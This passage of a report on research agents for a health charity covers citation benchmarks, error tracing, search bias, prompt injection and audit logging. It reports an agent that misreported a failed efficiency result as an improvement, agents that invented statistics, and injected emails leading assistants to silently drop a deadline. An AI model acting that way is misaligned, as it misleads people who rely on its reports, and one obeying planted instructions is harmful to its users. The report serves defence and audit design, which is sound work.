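| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 81.4% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 83.6% |

OpenAI's reports contained about 23 claims each, of which roughly three lacked confirmed support. In Grok's reports, about nine out of 19 did. All four agents did worse on claims that contained figures or dates than on descriptive ones. Perplexity's sources supported 89 percent of its descriptive claims but only 74 percent of its numerical ones. Someone with time to check only part of a report should therefore start with the figures and dates.

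DeepResearch Bench consists of 100 doctoral-level questions in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. OpenAI's agent had the lowest citation accuracy of the four agents tested on it but the highest in a separate test on investment reports, while Grok fell from second place to last. Investment reports consist mostly of figures, which may explain part of the change. The tests also used different methods, and the products may have changed between them. Whatever the cause, a score on general questions is weak evidence of how an agent will handle a charity's accounts.

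An agent can also rank highly on DeepResearch Bench without citing well, because the test scores a report's quality separately from its citations. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026), for example, ranks its agent above several commercial ones on the quality score. A buyer who sees a single figure from this test should ask whether it measures report quality or citations.

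### Citations that the agent drops

Some agents write informative reports with hardly any citations. *DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source research agents, and two of them, Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research, scored close to zero on citations because they rarely attached sources to their claims. Smolagents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, so using a strong model does not guarantee that an agent will cite its sources.

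A statement without a citation may still be correct. Tongyi scored 55 for factuality, while the third agent, LangChain Open Deep Research, scored 45. But the reader of an uncited report has to search for each source again, which uses up much of the time the agent saved.

### Which step introduces the error

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied where errors begin in the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, each of which divides the work among several agents. They compared each agent's output with the material that agent had received, instead of only comparing the final report with the original sources. This let them distinguish an agent that invented a claim from one that passed on a claim it had received.

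The evaluation used 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences from each agent per question. A model checked whether the input supported each sentence, whether that input had citations, and whether the agent had carried those citations forward. The table shows how often each step went wrong.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy extracts from one document | 4% | 6% | Not tested |
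| Summarise search results | 62% | 1% | 15% |
| Write research notes | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Write chapters | No such step | 62% | No such step |
| Assemble the report (lead agent) | 31% | 17% | 93% |

The results in the second row differ sharply. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one document at a time, whereas AI-Q summarises everything a search returns. Merging documents appears to be much riskier than shortening a single one, but the systems also used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging. TrajectoryKit ran a small model at every step, and its single-document summaries were much less reliable than MS-Agent's.

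Of the statements that needed a citation in the final reports, the cited sources supported 59 percent in AI-Q's reports, 29 percent in MS-Agent's and 7 percent in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's lead agent often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well for quality as MS-Agent's.

The lead agent introduced most of the faults in the final reports: 85 percent in AI-Q, 53 percent in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. The method may exaggerate the lead agent's share, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If a note contains an invented claim and the lead agent then drops the citation, the method counts only the lead agent's mistake.

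In AI-Q, about 31 percent of the faults in final reports were hallucinations, or sentences that the agent's input did not support. Most of the others were citation faults, in which the lead agent used a note without a source, left out the citation or gave only some of the sources needed. In MS-Agent, hallucinations made up about 11 percent of the faults, and some citations pointed to the system's own internal notes instead of the original documents. In a report for the charity, such a citation might read "note 7", and the trustees would have no way to open it.

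Some errors passed through several agents unchanged. In one example, the searching agent invented a claim, which the note-taking agent and then the lead agent copied accurately. Checking only the last step would have missed the error, because the summary was faithful to the notes.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the research notes with extracts from the original documents. The other added a sentence telling the lead agent not to use uncited information.

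| Version of AI-Q | Statements that the cited sources supported | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Citation precision falls when a report includes citations that do not help support its statements. Both changes require few resources and left the quality of the reports about the same, so they are worth trying. The gains are uncertain, because each figure for supported statements has a standard error of three to four points. Even after the changes, about 30 percent of the statements lacked adequate support.

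The measurements are approximate. When people classified 50 of the sentences, the automatic method matched their classifications on 76 percent. Errors of that size make small differences between agents unreliable, but they can't explain the gap between 1 percent and 62 percent.

For the charity, the results favour a design with fewer handovers. An agent could extract sentences from each set of minutes separately, label each sentence with the document's name, and write the report from those extracts. Anyone who doubted a claim could then compare it with the original wording.

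### Conflicting and outdated files

Most of these tests use public web pages, but researchers have begun to test agents on company documents. *DRBench* (2025) contains 100 research tasks that require an agent to combine public web pages with a company's private files. Rao and colleagues also use the name "DRBench" for DeepResearch Bench, which is a different test.

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) simulates the shared workspaces of 30 projects, with chats, emails, reports, slides and figures. It includes two kinds of conflict. In the first, two sources disagree about the same information, and the agent has to identify the conflict or determine which value applies. In the second, people have revised a record several times while earlier copies remain unchanged, and the agent has to find the value at a given date or trace the revisions. The right answers are known because the workspaces are simulated,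 but a real shared drive also contains conflicts that nobody has noticed.

The charity's drive might hold five drafts of its air quality policy and the version the board approved. All six are nearly identical, so a search by meaning will return them together. If the drafts call for monitors at 40 schools and the approved policy calls for 30, an agent that goes by the most common figure will wrongly report 40. It might also combine sentences from a draft and the approved version into a summary that matches neither.

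Someone at the charity therefore has to mark documents as drafts, approved or superseded. Code can then exclude the drafts or label them in the report. If two approved documents disagree, the agent should give both figures with their dates instead of choosing one. If the agent has permission to open the old policy but not its replacement, it will have no sign of a conflict.

Outdated files cause the kind of error that POLITICO's tool made about Roe v. Wade, but deleting them would be a poor solution because a trustee may need to know what the policy was in 2022. A safer solution is for the report to include the date in the sentence, with "In March 2024 the board agreed to" rather than "The board supports". The date should come from the document's contents, not the file's properties.

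### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The charity's school nursing project failed because the council refused the grant. Suppose the council told the director by telephone and nobody recorded the call. An agent could then quote the March 2024 minutes in full, including the condition about the grant, and cite them correctly, but still leave the trustee thinking that the project might have gone ahead. None of the citation tests above would detect a problem, because the report would be faithful to its sources.

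The agent can reduce this risk by reporting what it failed to find. For example, it could write, "The board agreed to the project subject to a grant; a search of the 2024 accounts and later minutes found no record of the grant or any spending." That would prompt the trustee to ask the director. Someone involved at the time should also read any summary that explains why the organisation made a decision, since minutes often omit the reasons.

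The charity can test for these problems before it relies on the agent. Long-serving staff could write 40 questions to which they know the answers, including some whose answers changed over time and some that cannot be answered from the files. A few should be about invented projects, like the question about the Basket Weavers Guild, to see whether the agent reports that it found nothing. Staff should then check at least 30 individual statements against the cited files, since a much smaller sample could easily contain no errors by chance.

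## Who controls what an agent reads, and why does it matter?

An agent can accurately summarise every document it reads and still mislead its readers if those documents are unrepresentative. The selection depends partly on the model, which picks the search terms and when to stop searching, and partly on the people who decide which sources it can reach. Those people's choices also affect how easily an outsider can mislead the agent and how much information it could leak.

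### Four ways to supply an agent with documents

An organisation can supply documents in four main ways, and the health charity would probably need more than one of them.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it misses | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed index built from official data feeds | Planted sites and unofficial copies of a text | Anything outside the feeds, and anything published since the last update | The programmers who run the index |
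| Allowlist of sites | Unknown sites and imitations of real ones | New outlets, and stories that only unlisted sites carry | Someone who knows the subject, such as the policy manager |
| Open web search | The organisation's own blind spots | Paywalled pages, and pages that the search engine ranks low | The search company, which can change its ranking without notice |
| Internal documents opened under a user's permissions | Disclosure of files that the user may not open | Files closed to that user, and anything nobody wrote down | IT staff, and everyone who shares a file |

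Parlex, for example, used a fixed index of parliamentary data. But official or approved sources can still contain text written by outsiders. A parliament's feed may include written evidence from members of the public, and a newspaper on an allowlist may print readers' comments below its articles. Controlling the sources also doesn't guarantee a faithful report. POLITICO's tool wrote about invented lobby groups even though it drew on an archive of edited articles.

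An allowlist works only if ordinary code enforces it. A model told to use certain sites can still open others, so the search tool should block any address that isn't on the list. With open web search, nobody can predict what the agent will find. In the Princeton study, for example, agents found the answers to their test questions on public websites.

### How the order of search results can change a conclusion

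Suppose a trustee asks whether air monitors outside schools lead to cleaner air, and the first two studies the agent opens both conclude that they do. The agent may then search for similar studies and stop before it finds one with a different result. Its report could be one-sided even if every citation is accurate.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the ranking of search results affects what an agent reads. They took a public research agent, Open Deep Research, and replaced its search tool so that it could search only a fixed set of documents on each of 36 debate topics. Each document had a score from −1 (opposes a claim) to +1 (supports it). The agent researched each topic twice, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing documents ranked first. The researchers compared the average scores of the documents it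 read each time.

Over 216 runs, the average scores for the first two documents differed by 0.58 between the two orders, on a 2-point scale. In 49 percent of the runs, the average fell into a different category (positive, neutral or negative) from the whole set. Both runs in a pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search the queries differed in 64 percent of the pairs.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers arranged the results to favour one side. On medical questions, the gap was 0.24 in one set of 200 questions and about 0.04 in another. The scores also measure what the agent read rather than what it wrote, and a good model might detect that its evidence was one-sided. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024.

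Xiao and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to documents the search was likely to favour. Software first predicts the score of every document in the set, including those the agent never opens. It then adjusts the average prediction with the documents that the agent did read:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)

Here m̄ is the average predicted score of all N documents, and K is the maximum number of searches. For each document read, Y is its actual score, m its predicted score, p the probability that the agent would select it, and s the probability that the search would last that long.

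In an example with ten documents, each with a predicted score of 0, an agent always makes two searches, so s is 1. It reads a supporting document, scored 1, that it had a 40 percent chance of selecting, and an opposing one, scored −1, that it had a 10 percent chance of selecting. The plain average of their scores is 0. The formula changes the first score to 1 / (10 × 0.4), or 0.25, and the second to −1 / (10 × 0.1), or −1, and their average gives an estimate of −0.375. A single unlikely document can change such an estimate greatly, so in this test the researchers kept only half of the correction, which would make the estimate here about −0.19.

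In the test with the public agent, the method cut the gap between the two orders from 0.58 to 0.07 and the average error against the whole set's true score from 0.57 to 0.23. Most of that improvement seems to come from the predictions, because using them alone, ignoring what the agent read, gave an error of 0.24 and no gap. In a longer test of up to ten searches, a simpler adjustment had a lower error than the proposed correction, 0.24 against 0.31.

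The method also needs a known set of documents and a record of the probability of each selection. The charity is unlikely to get those probabilities from a commercial product, and nobody has a full list of the relevant documents on the open web. Xiao and colleagues also prove that this kind of correction can't reveal how much the search order changed what the agent read. Measuring that requires running the search in different ways and comparing the results. The charity can do a rough version by asking once for evidence that the monitors work and once for evidence that they don't. If the two reports reach opposite conclusions, the trustee should see both.

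### When a failed download looks like a quiet day

An index is a copy that starts to go out of date as soon as the software makes it. The parliament may replace a bill's text at the same web address, withdraw a document, or change its data format so that the collecting code no longer recognises any bills. The agent then searches an old or incomplete copy without any sign that something is wrong.

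Most agents in the Princeton study coped well when a tool failed, and Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends causing such faults on purpose during tests. But an agent can respond only to a fault it encounters. If the download fails at 3:00 and the agent searches the index at 7:00, the search works normally but finds nothing new. The charity could disconnect the feed one night and check what the morning email contains.

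The simplest way to detect a failure is to count the texts that arrive each day, before the agent discards the irrelevant ones. If the parliament publishes an average of eight texts per sitting day, and they appear independently of each other, a day with none should occur about once in 3,000 sitting days, so a count of zero almost certainly means a fault. If the average is two, a zero should occur about one day in seven and is only weak evidence of a fault. The code also needs the parliament's calendar to avoid raising false alarms every day of the summer recess.

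A website may return a login page or a maintenance notice, which the software saves as if it were an article. A count won't detect these failures, but checking the length of each text and looking for identical pages will catch most of them.

Overlapping time windows can repair short failures. Each morning, the software requests all texts from the past seven days, rather than only those since the last run, and discards the ones it already has. If Tuesday's download fails, Wednesday's retrieves the missing texts. The agent also picks up texts that the parliament published late under an earlier date. The software has to compare versions as well as bill numbers, or it will discard an amended bill as a duplicate. If a failure lasts longer than seven days, someone has to fetch the missing texts separately.

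The third check is a test item with a known answer. Each morning, code could take the newest bill from the parliament's public web page and search for it in the index. Searching for a bill from last year would show that the index responds, but not that it is current. To check that the index holds the latest versions, the code could request the current text of a bill that a committee has just amended.

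The results of these checks belong in the email. A line such as "No relevant bills among 43 new texts, checked at 7:02" gives the policy team some reason to believe the day was quiet.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A model receives both its instructions and its documents as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection, someone puts text in a web page, email or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

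In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario close to the charity's work, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that otherwise looks ordinary.

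In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the human attackers with groups of AI agents that shared notes. The groups could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios, and an attempt succeeded if the target model called a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. Another test, *INFUSE* (2026), covers 40 tasks.

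| Test | What the figure counts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Single attempts by people | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE* | Runs that contained an attack | 19.6% on average |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios in which any of up to 320 attempts succeeded | 34% for Gemini 4 Argon, 90% to 99% for six other models |

These rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. An attacker with a 0.5 percent chance of success per attempt would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

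Real attackers usually have a harder task than the attackers in these tests. The competitors could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the extra defences Google puts around its models and asked for mostly harmless actions, which look less suspicious than harmful ones.

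Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. By autumn 2026, less than 1 percent of the attacks from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. New attacks can still succeed if the attacking model is strong enough. Gemini 4 Argon resisted nearly everything that weaker attacking models tried within 150 attempts, but attacks by Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios. As attackers get better models, the charity's agent may become easier to mislead even if the agent doesn't change.

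Planted instructions are already on the public web, though most are crude. Google searched for them in Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot but leaves out most social media. It found mainly pranks, notes to AI readers and attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and only a few attempts to steal data. Malicious instructions increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Promotional instructions may matter most for media monitoring, because they could bias a summary in favour of one company. One site led AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, which could stall an unattended morning run.

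Later reports suggest more serious intentions. In July 2026, the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). Forcepoint, another security firm, saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools (Help Net Security, *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*). Google's own security staff don't expect a final fix, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

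### Websites built for AI readers

A site can also mislead an agent by publishing false claims where the agent is likely to search, without using hidden instructions. The best-known example, the Moscow-based Pravda network, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. It runs about 182 domains across 74 countries, according to the Australian university UTS (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network publishes for AI chatbots rather than human readers (Meduza, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, 2025).

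In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. NewsGuard asked specifically about those claims, so the figure is not an error rate for news in general. Chatbots did much better in the 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard described earlier.

Citations of state media are a milder and more common problem. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Nearly one in five answers referred to outlets controlled by the Russian state, some of which the EU has banned (The Insider, *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*). Researchers were still finding citations of banned outlets in July 2026 (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). Such a citation can be appropriate,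 for example when an answer about peace talks needs to give Russia's position, but the reader needs to know whose position it is.

To keep such a network out with a blocklist, the charity would have to list all 182 domains and add new ones as they appear. An allowlist excludes them from the start, but it doesn't help if a newspaper on the list repeats one of the network's claims.

### Limiting what an agent can reach and send

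An attacker can steal a file through an agent only if the agent reads text the attacker supplied, can open the file, and can send its contents somewhere. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Kurakin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their results and advise against relying only on the model's own resistance.

The charity's morning agent reads only public bills, so it has nothing secret to reveal. It could still, for example, email a false summary to the press list. The programmers can prevent that by writing the four recipients' addresses into the code, so that the agent supplies only the text. An agent that reads internal files needs stricter limits. It should not search the open web in the same run, because even a web search sends words to an outside company.

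An agent can also disclose secrets when it has a legitimate reason to publish. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) covers a simulation by the data security company Cyberhaven, in which agents with permission to publish externally disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks. Cyberhaven sells protection against such leaks, and invented tasks may be harder or easier than real ones. But a rate that high is a good reason not to let any agent that handles confidential files publish.

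Limiting what an agent can send does not prevent harmful omissions. In the email scenario, the agent caused harm by leaving the deadline out of the summary, which required no power to send anything. The main defence in such cases is control over what the agent reads. But an inbox has to accept email from strangers, so ordinary code should list every new message by sender and subject below the summary.

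### An agent that can read everything can reveal everything

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's emails and documents, shows employees only material they already have permission to view. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that this is often far more than anyone intended. Staff share folders with the whole company, create public links and forget about them. Before AI assistants, finding a sensitive file in such a folder took hours of searching, which put most people off, but an agent can search thousands of folders for them.

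The video in John's title is a sketch in which Copilot tells an employee about her own dismissal. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that he had seen many real cases of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. But he has a product to sell and gave no details.

A better-documented failure came to light in February 2026. Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, even where a company had set rules to block this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says the error was discovered on 21 January and affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. A notice about the error appeared on a support dashboard for NHS staff in England. According to GMX, the NHS told BBC News that the emails stayed with the people who had written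 them and that no patient information had been exposed.

The harm therefore seems to have been small, because Copilot summarised users' own emails for those same users. But the labels and the blocking rules were supposed to keep these emails out of Copilot, and neither did. An organisation can't assume a label works until it has tested one, for example by marking a harmless document as confidential and asking the assistant about it every week.

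Outsiders may also be able to exploit an assistant's access. In June 2025, researchers described a flaw in Copilot as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, one that requires no action from the user.

Many organisations introduce AI tools without first fully reviewing permissions. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 people who manage Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 staff. Only 43 percent had completed a full permissions review beforehand, and 22 percent had a formal policy on what agents may access. Although 83 percent said they knew exactly who could open sensitive data, only 4 percent could have produced a complete access report within an hour. Syskit, which ran the survey, sells permissions management software, but that commercial interest is unlikely to explain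 the gap between the last two figures.

Permissions become more complicated when an agent runs on a schedule, because no user is present when it runs. In the survey, 9 percent of organisations let an agent inherit all the permissions of the person who set it up. Suppose the charity's director sets up a weekly summary of internal documents for the policy team. If the agent inherits the director's permissions, it can open the salary file and the redundancy plan, and the summary could include a line from either and reach four people who aren't allowed to open those files. The agent should have its own account, which can open only the files that every recipient may open. If the trustees need a fuller summary, it should be produced in a separate run.

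### What a narrow list leaves out

Every limit on what an agent reads also removes something useful. If the charity's staff draw up the allowlist, they will probably choose outlets they already read, and may leave out motoring groups that oppose the charity's air quality campaign. The agent will then find the same one-sided evidence every morning, and the repetition may make that evidence seem stronger than it is. It will also miss a new local newsletter that reports on school nurses until someone hears of the newsletter and adds it to the list.

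Xiao and colleagues give a formula for how much the missing documents could change the average score. If ρ is the share of relevant documents that the agent can't reach, and θ is the average score of those it can reach, on the same scale from −1 to +1, then the average for all relevant documents lies between (1 − ρ)θ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ + ρ. If the reachable documents average 0.5 and the list excludes 20 percent of the relevant ones, the overall average is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the full evidence is still favourable. If the list excludes 40 percent, the range is −0.1 to 0.7, and the charity can't tell which side the full evidence supports.

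The charity can roughly estimate ρ by running an open web search once a month and counting how many relevant documents come from unlisted sites. The agent running the search should have no access to internal files or email, so that a planted page can do little harm. A person, ideally from outside the policy team, can then decide which new sites to add to the list. It would also help to require that the list include a few organisations that disagree with the charity.

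## What must be recorded so that an agent's work can be audited?

To audit an agent's work, an organisation needs a log of the agent's actions, the provenance of each claim (a link to the passage it came from), and a record of who approved what. None of these can replace the others. Suppose a council officer tells the health charity that its latest briefing is wrong, because the local government bill allows councils to measure air pollution outside schools but doesn't require them to. The action log would show that the agent opened the bill at 7:04, but not which passage the mistaken sentence came from. A link to the passage wouldn't show who put the sentence in the briefing. The approval record would identify that person, but not what the agent had given her.

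*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a single ledger that connects technical records with approvals and waivers, from a model's training through its deployment and monitoring. Auditing an agent also requires records of the individual steps in each run.

### Five conditions for an audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence, so even a skilled auditor can do little if the system kept none.

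They divide auditability into five dimensions and argue that an audit needs all of them. The examples in the table are from the charity.

| Dimension | Question for the auditor | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log shows a database query but not the search words or the results |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows the email that went out but not an earlier attempt that a filter blocked |
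| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The charity requires the latest version of each bill, but the log has no field for the version |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The log names the email tool but not the person who changed the agent's instructions |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Anyone with access to the log can edit it without leaving a trace |

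An auditor checking whether an agent followed a policy may have to answer "undecidable" instead of "complied" or "violated", and one missing field is enough to cause this. If the charity's log has no field for the version of a bill, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule about versions, however many entries it contains.

Evidence for these dimensions can be gathered before, during and after a run. Before an agent starts work, programmers can inspect its code and settings. They may detect that the email tool keeps no log, but they can't tell what the agent will do in a future run. During a run, software placed between the model and its tools can enforce the rules by blocking a request or asking a person to approve it, and can record the decision. It can do this only for requests that pass through it. After a run, an auditor can reconstruct events by combining evidence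 from several systems, but can't add a field that nobody recorded, so the charity has to choose its fields before the first run.

Recording an agent's tool calls as it runs adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program that checks each tool call and writes a protected record of it. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Reconstructing what happened without logs is much less reliable. One method hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote it. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method's attributions were correct only 22 to 24 percent of the time. All this evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they haven't yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

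### Linking each claim to a passage

A complete action log can still leave a reader unable to check a report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that tried to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method was more accurate but used 23 percent more computation and took 18 percent longer. The agent nevertheless reported an improvement in efficiency. The logs recorded what had run, but outside evaluators spent hours reading them and the code to work out how the agent had reached that conclusion.

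Rasheed and colleagues therefore call an agent auditable only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them. They propose four measures, which the charity could apply to an email containing ten claims:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace to a source. If eight of the ten have a complete trail, coverage is 80 percent.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations that support their claims. If the email has ten citations and seven do so, soundness is 70 percent.
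- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports. If the sources conflict on four points and the email mentions one, the score is 25 percent.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

The citation tests described earlier showed that coverage means little without soundness. The measures are still proposals, and Rasheed and colleagues illustrate them with a small example rather than results from working agents.

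The usual way to store such links is a provenance graph, a network that connects each output to whatever went into it. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common vocabulary that distinguishes entities, activities and agents. In the charity's case, the bill is an entity, writing the summary is an activity that used it, and the email is another entity that the activity produced. The policy manager is an agent, because the standard uses the word for anyone or anything that bears responsibility.

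Such a graph can show that the email came from the bill without showing that the bill supports what the email claims. Rasheed and colleagues propose adding links labelled "supports" or "contradicts" and storing the relevant excerpt with each source.

*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) builds provenance graphs from ordinary logs after a run. The order of events in a log doesn't reliably show which steps depended on others, because neighbouring steps may be unrelated and a late step may use a document from much earlier. The software records a firm link when a tool call contains an identifier, such as a filename or web address, that appeared in an earlier result. It stores looser matches, such as shared search terms, as candidate links and keeps them distinguishable from the firm ones even after a language model has helped to sort them. The system is a prototype, and the researchers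 have marked the correct links by hand in only ten logs and have not yet published a full evaluation. It is safer for the charity to record the links during the run than to infer them later.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works in this field and found three gaps. Few systems recorded detailed provenance and used it for several purposes, such as checking claims, finding faults and enforcing rules. No benchmark tested the whole chain from source to outcome. The system descriptions also gave little sign of tamper-evident records, which reveal later changes. The researchers collected these works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems that do better.

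### A sample record

The table shows the record for the sentence that the council officer disputed. Nobody approves the morning email before it is sent, so the reviewer in the record is the person who later approved the sentence for the charity's briefing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and record number | Run 212, record 38 |
| Time | 10 March 2026, 07:04:12 |
| Model and prompt version | Supplier's model of 2 February 2026; charity's instructions, version 14 |
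| Query | Bills and revised texts published since the last run |
| Document identifier | Local government bill, as introduced |
| Document hash | 9c41…e7 |
| Passage used | Clause 41: "A local authority must measure air pollution outside each school in its area." |
| Output sentence | "Clause 41 would require councils to measure air pollution outside every school." |
| Reviewer | Senior policy officer |
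| Decision | Approved for the briefing, 10 March 2026, 09:14 |
| Hash of the previous record | 52b0…1d |

The document hash is a short code calculated from the bill's text, so a different text gives a different code. With this record, the policy manager can find the fault in a few minutes. The sentence matches the passage, so the agent summarised it faithfully. But the agent used the bill as introduced, and a committee had since changed "must" to "may" and moved the provision to clause 43, so she needs to repair the step that selects the version. She can also search the log for the same hash to find every other email that relied on the old text.

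The log also needs a line for every text the agent fetched, showing whether the agent opened the text and whether it reported it, because no sentence in the report can be traced back to a bill the agent rejected. The charity can use these lines to check for missed bills, and they take up little space because most are short.

### When a confirmation is not an approval

Organisations often state that a person approves everything an agent sends. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check such a statement until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to test it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the statement is true.

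Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires permission before each external email with an attachment is sent. The permission must name the recipient and the exact file. One email went to a press address after a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window. The agent's log recorded the confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions had issued none for that email. The email therefore broke the policy, and this one case disproved the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log had been lost, so the right verdict was "undecidable", because the missing record did not show that permission had never been given.

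One confirmed exception disproves the claim, but proving it is much harder because it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records.

The charity can apply the same idea by recording each approval with a hash of the text the policy officer saw. If the agent changes a sentence after she approves the briefing, the briefing's hash will no longer match the recorded one. A matching hash doesn't show that she read the text carefully or understood it.

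### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash chain makes it harder to alter a log without anyone noticing, because each record's hash also depends on the hash before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, calculates each one from the previous hash, the record's number and its contents:

hash of record n = H(hash of record n − 1, n, contents of record n)

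H is a hash function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A toy version leaves out the record numbers and uses a single number as the contents of each record. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the contents and dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
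| Original contents | 12 | 30 | 45 |
| Original hashes | 12 | 17 | 67 |
| Contents after someone alters record 2 | 12 | 31 | 45 |
| Hashes calculated from the altered contents | 12 | 18 | 74 |

If a forger changes the 30 to 31 but not the stored hashes, a checker who recalculates the hashes gets 18 for record 2 instead of the logged 17. If the forger also changes the 17 to 18, the hash of record 3 no longer matches. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash.

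Anyone who controls the whole log can change a record and recalculate the hashes that follow. The resulting sequence, 12, 18, 74, is as consistent as the original. Deleting record 3 also leaves a shorter but valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that work on genetic designs, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log. The remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of records outside the operator's control. If the charity's accountant holds a note reading "3 records, 67", checking the log against it reveals both the rewriting and the deletion.

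The charity could email such a line to its accountant every evening. Changes made before the email is sent would still go undetected, so an organisation with more at stake should send it more often. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also discusses using timestamping services and public blockchains for this purpose, while keeping the sensitive records private.

### Records that are false or missing from the start

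A hash chain protects a record only after it has been written. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system that uses a hash chain to protect the events it receives. The paper states that completeness is not a goal, and the system can't guarantee that it receives every event.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether a hash chain detects log entries that are false when written. In 14 runs, they made a coding agent's harness, the software around the model, omit the model's reply from the log. In another 14, they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

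Logs can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. The researchers ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the log looked complete but lacked tool calls that the model had requested. The harness had rejected some replies, for example because they contained several calls at once, and had recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

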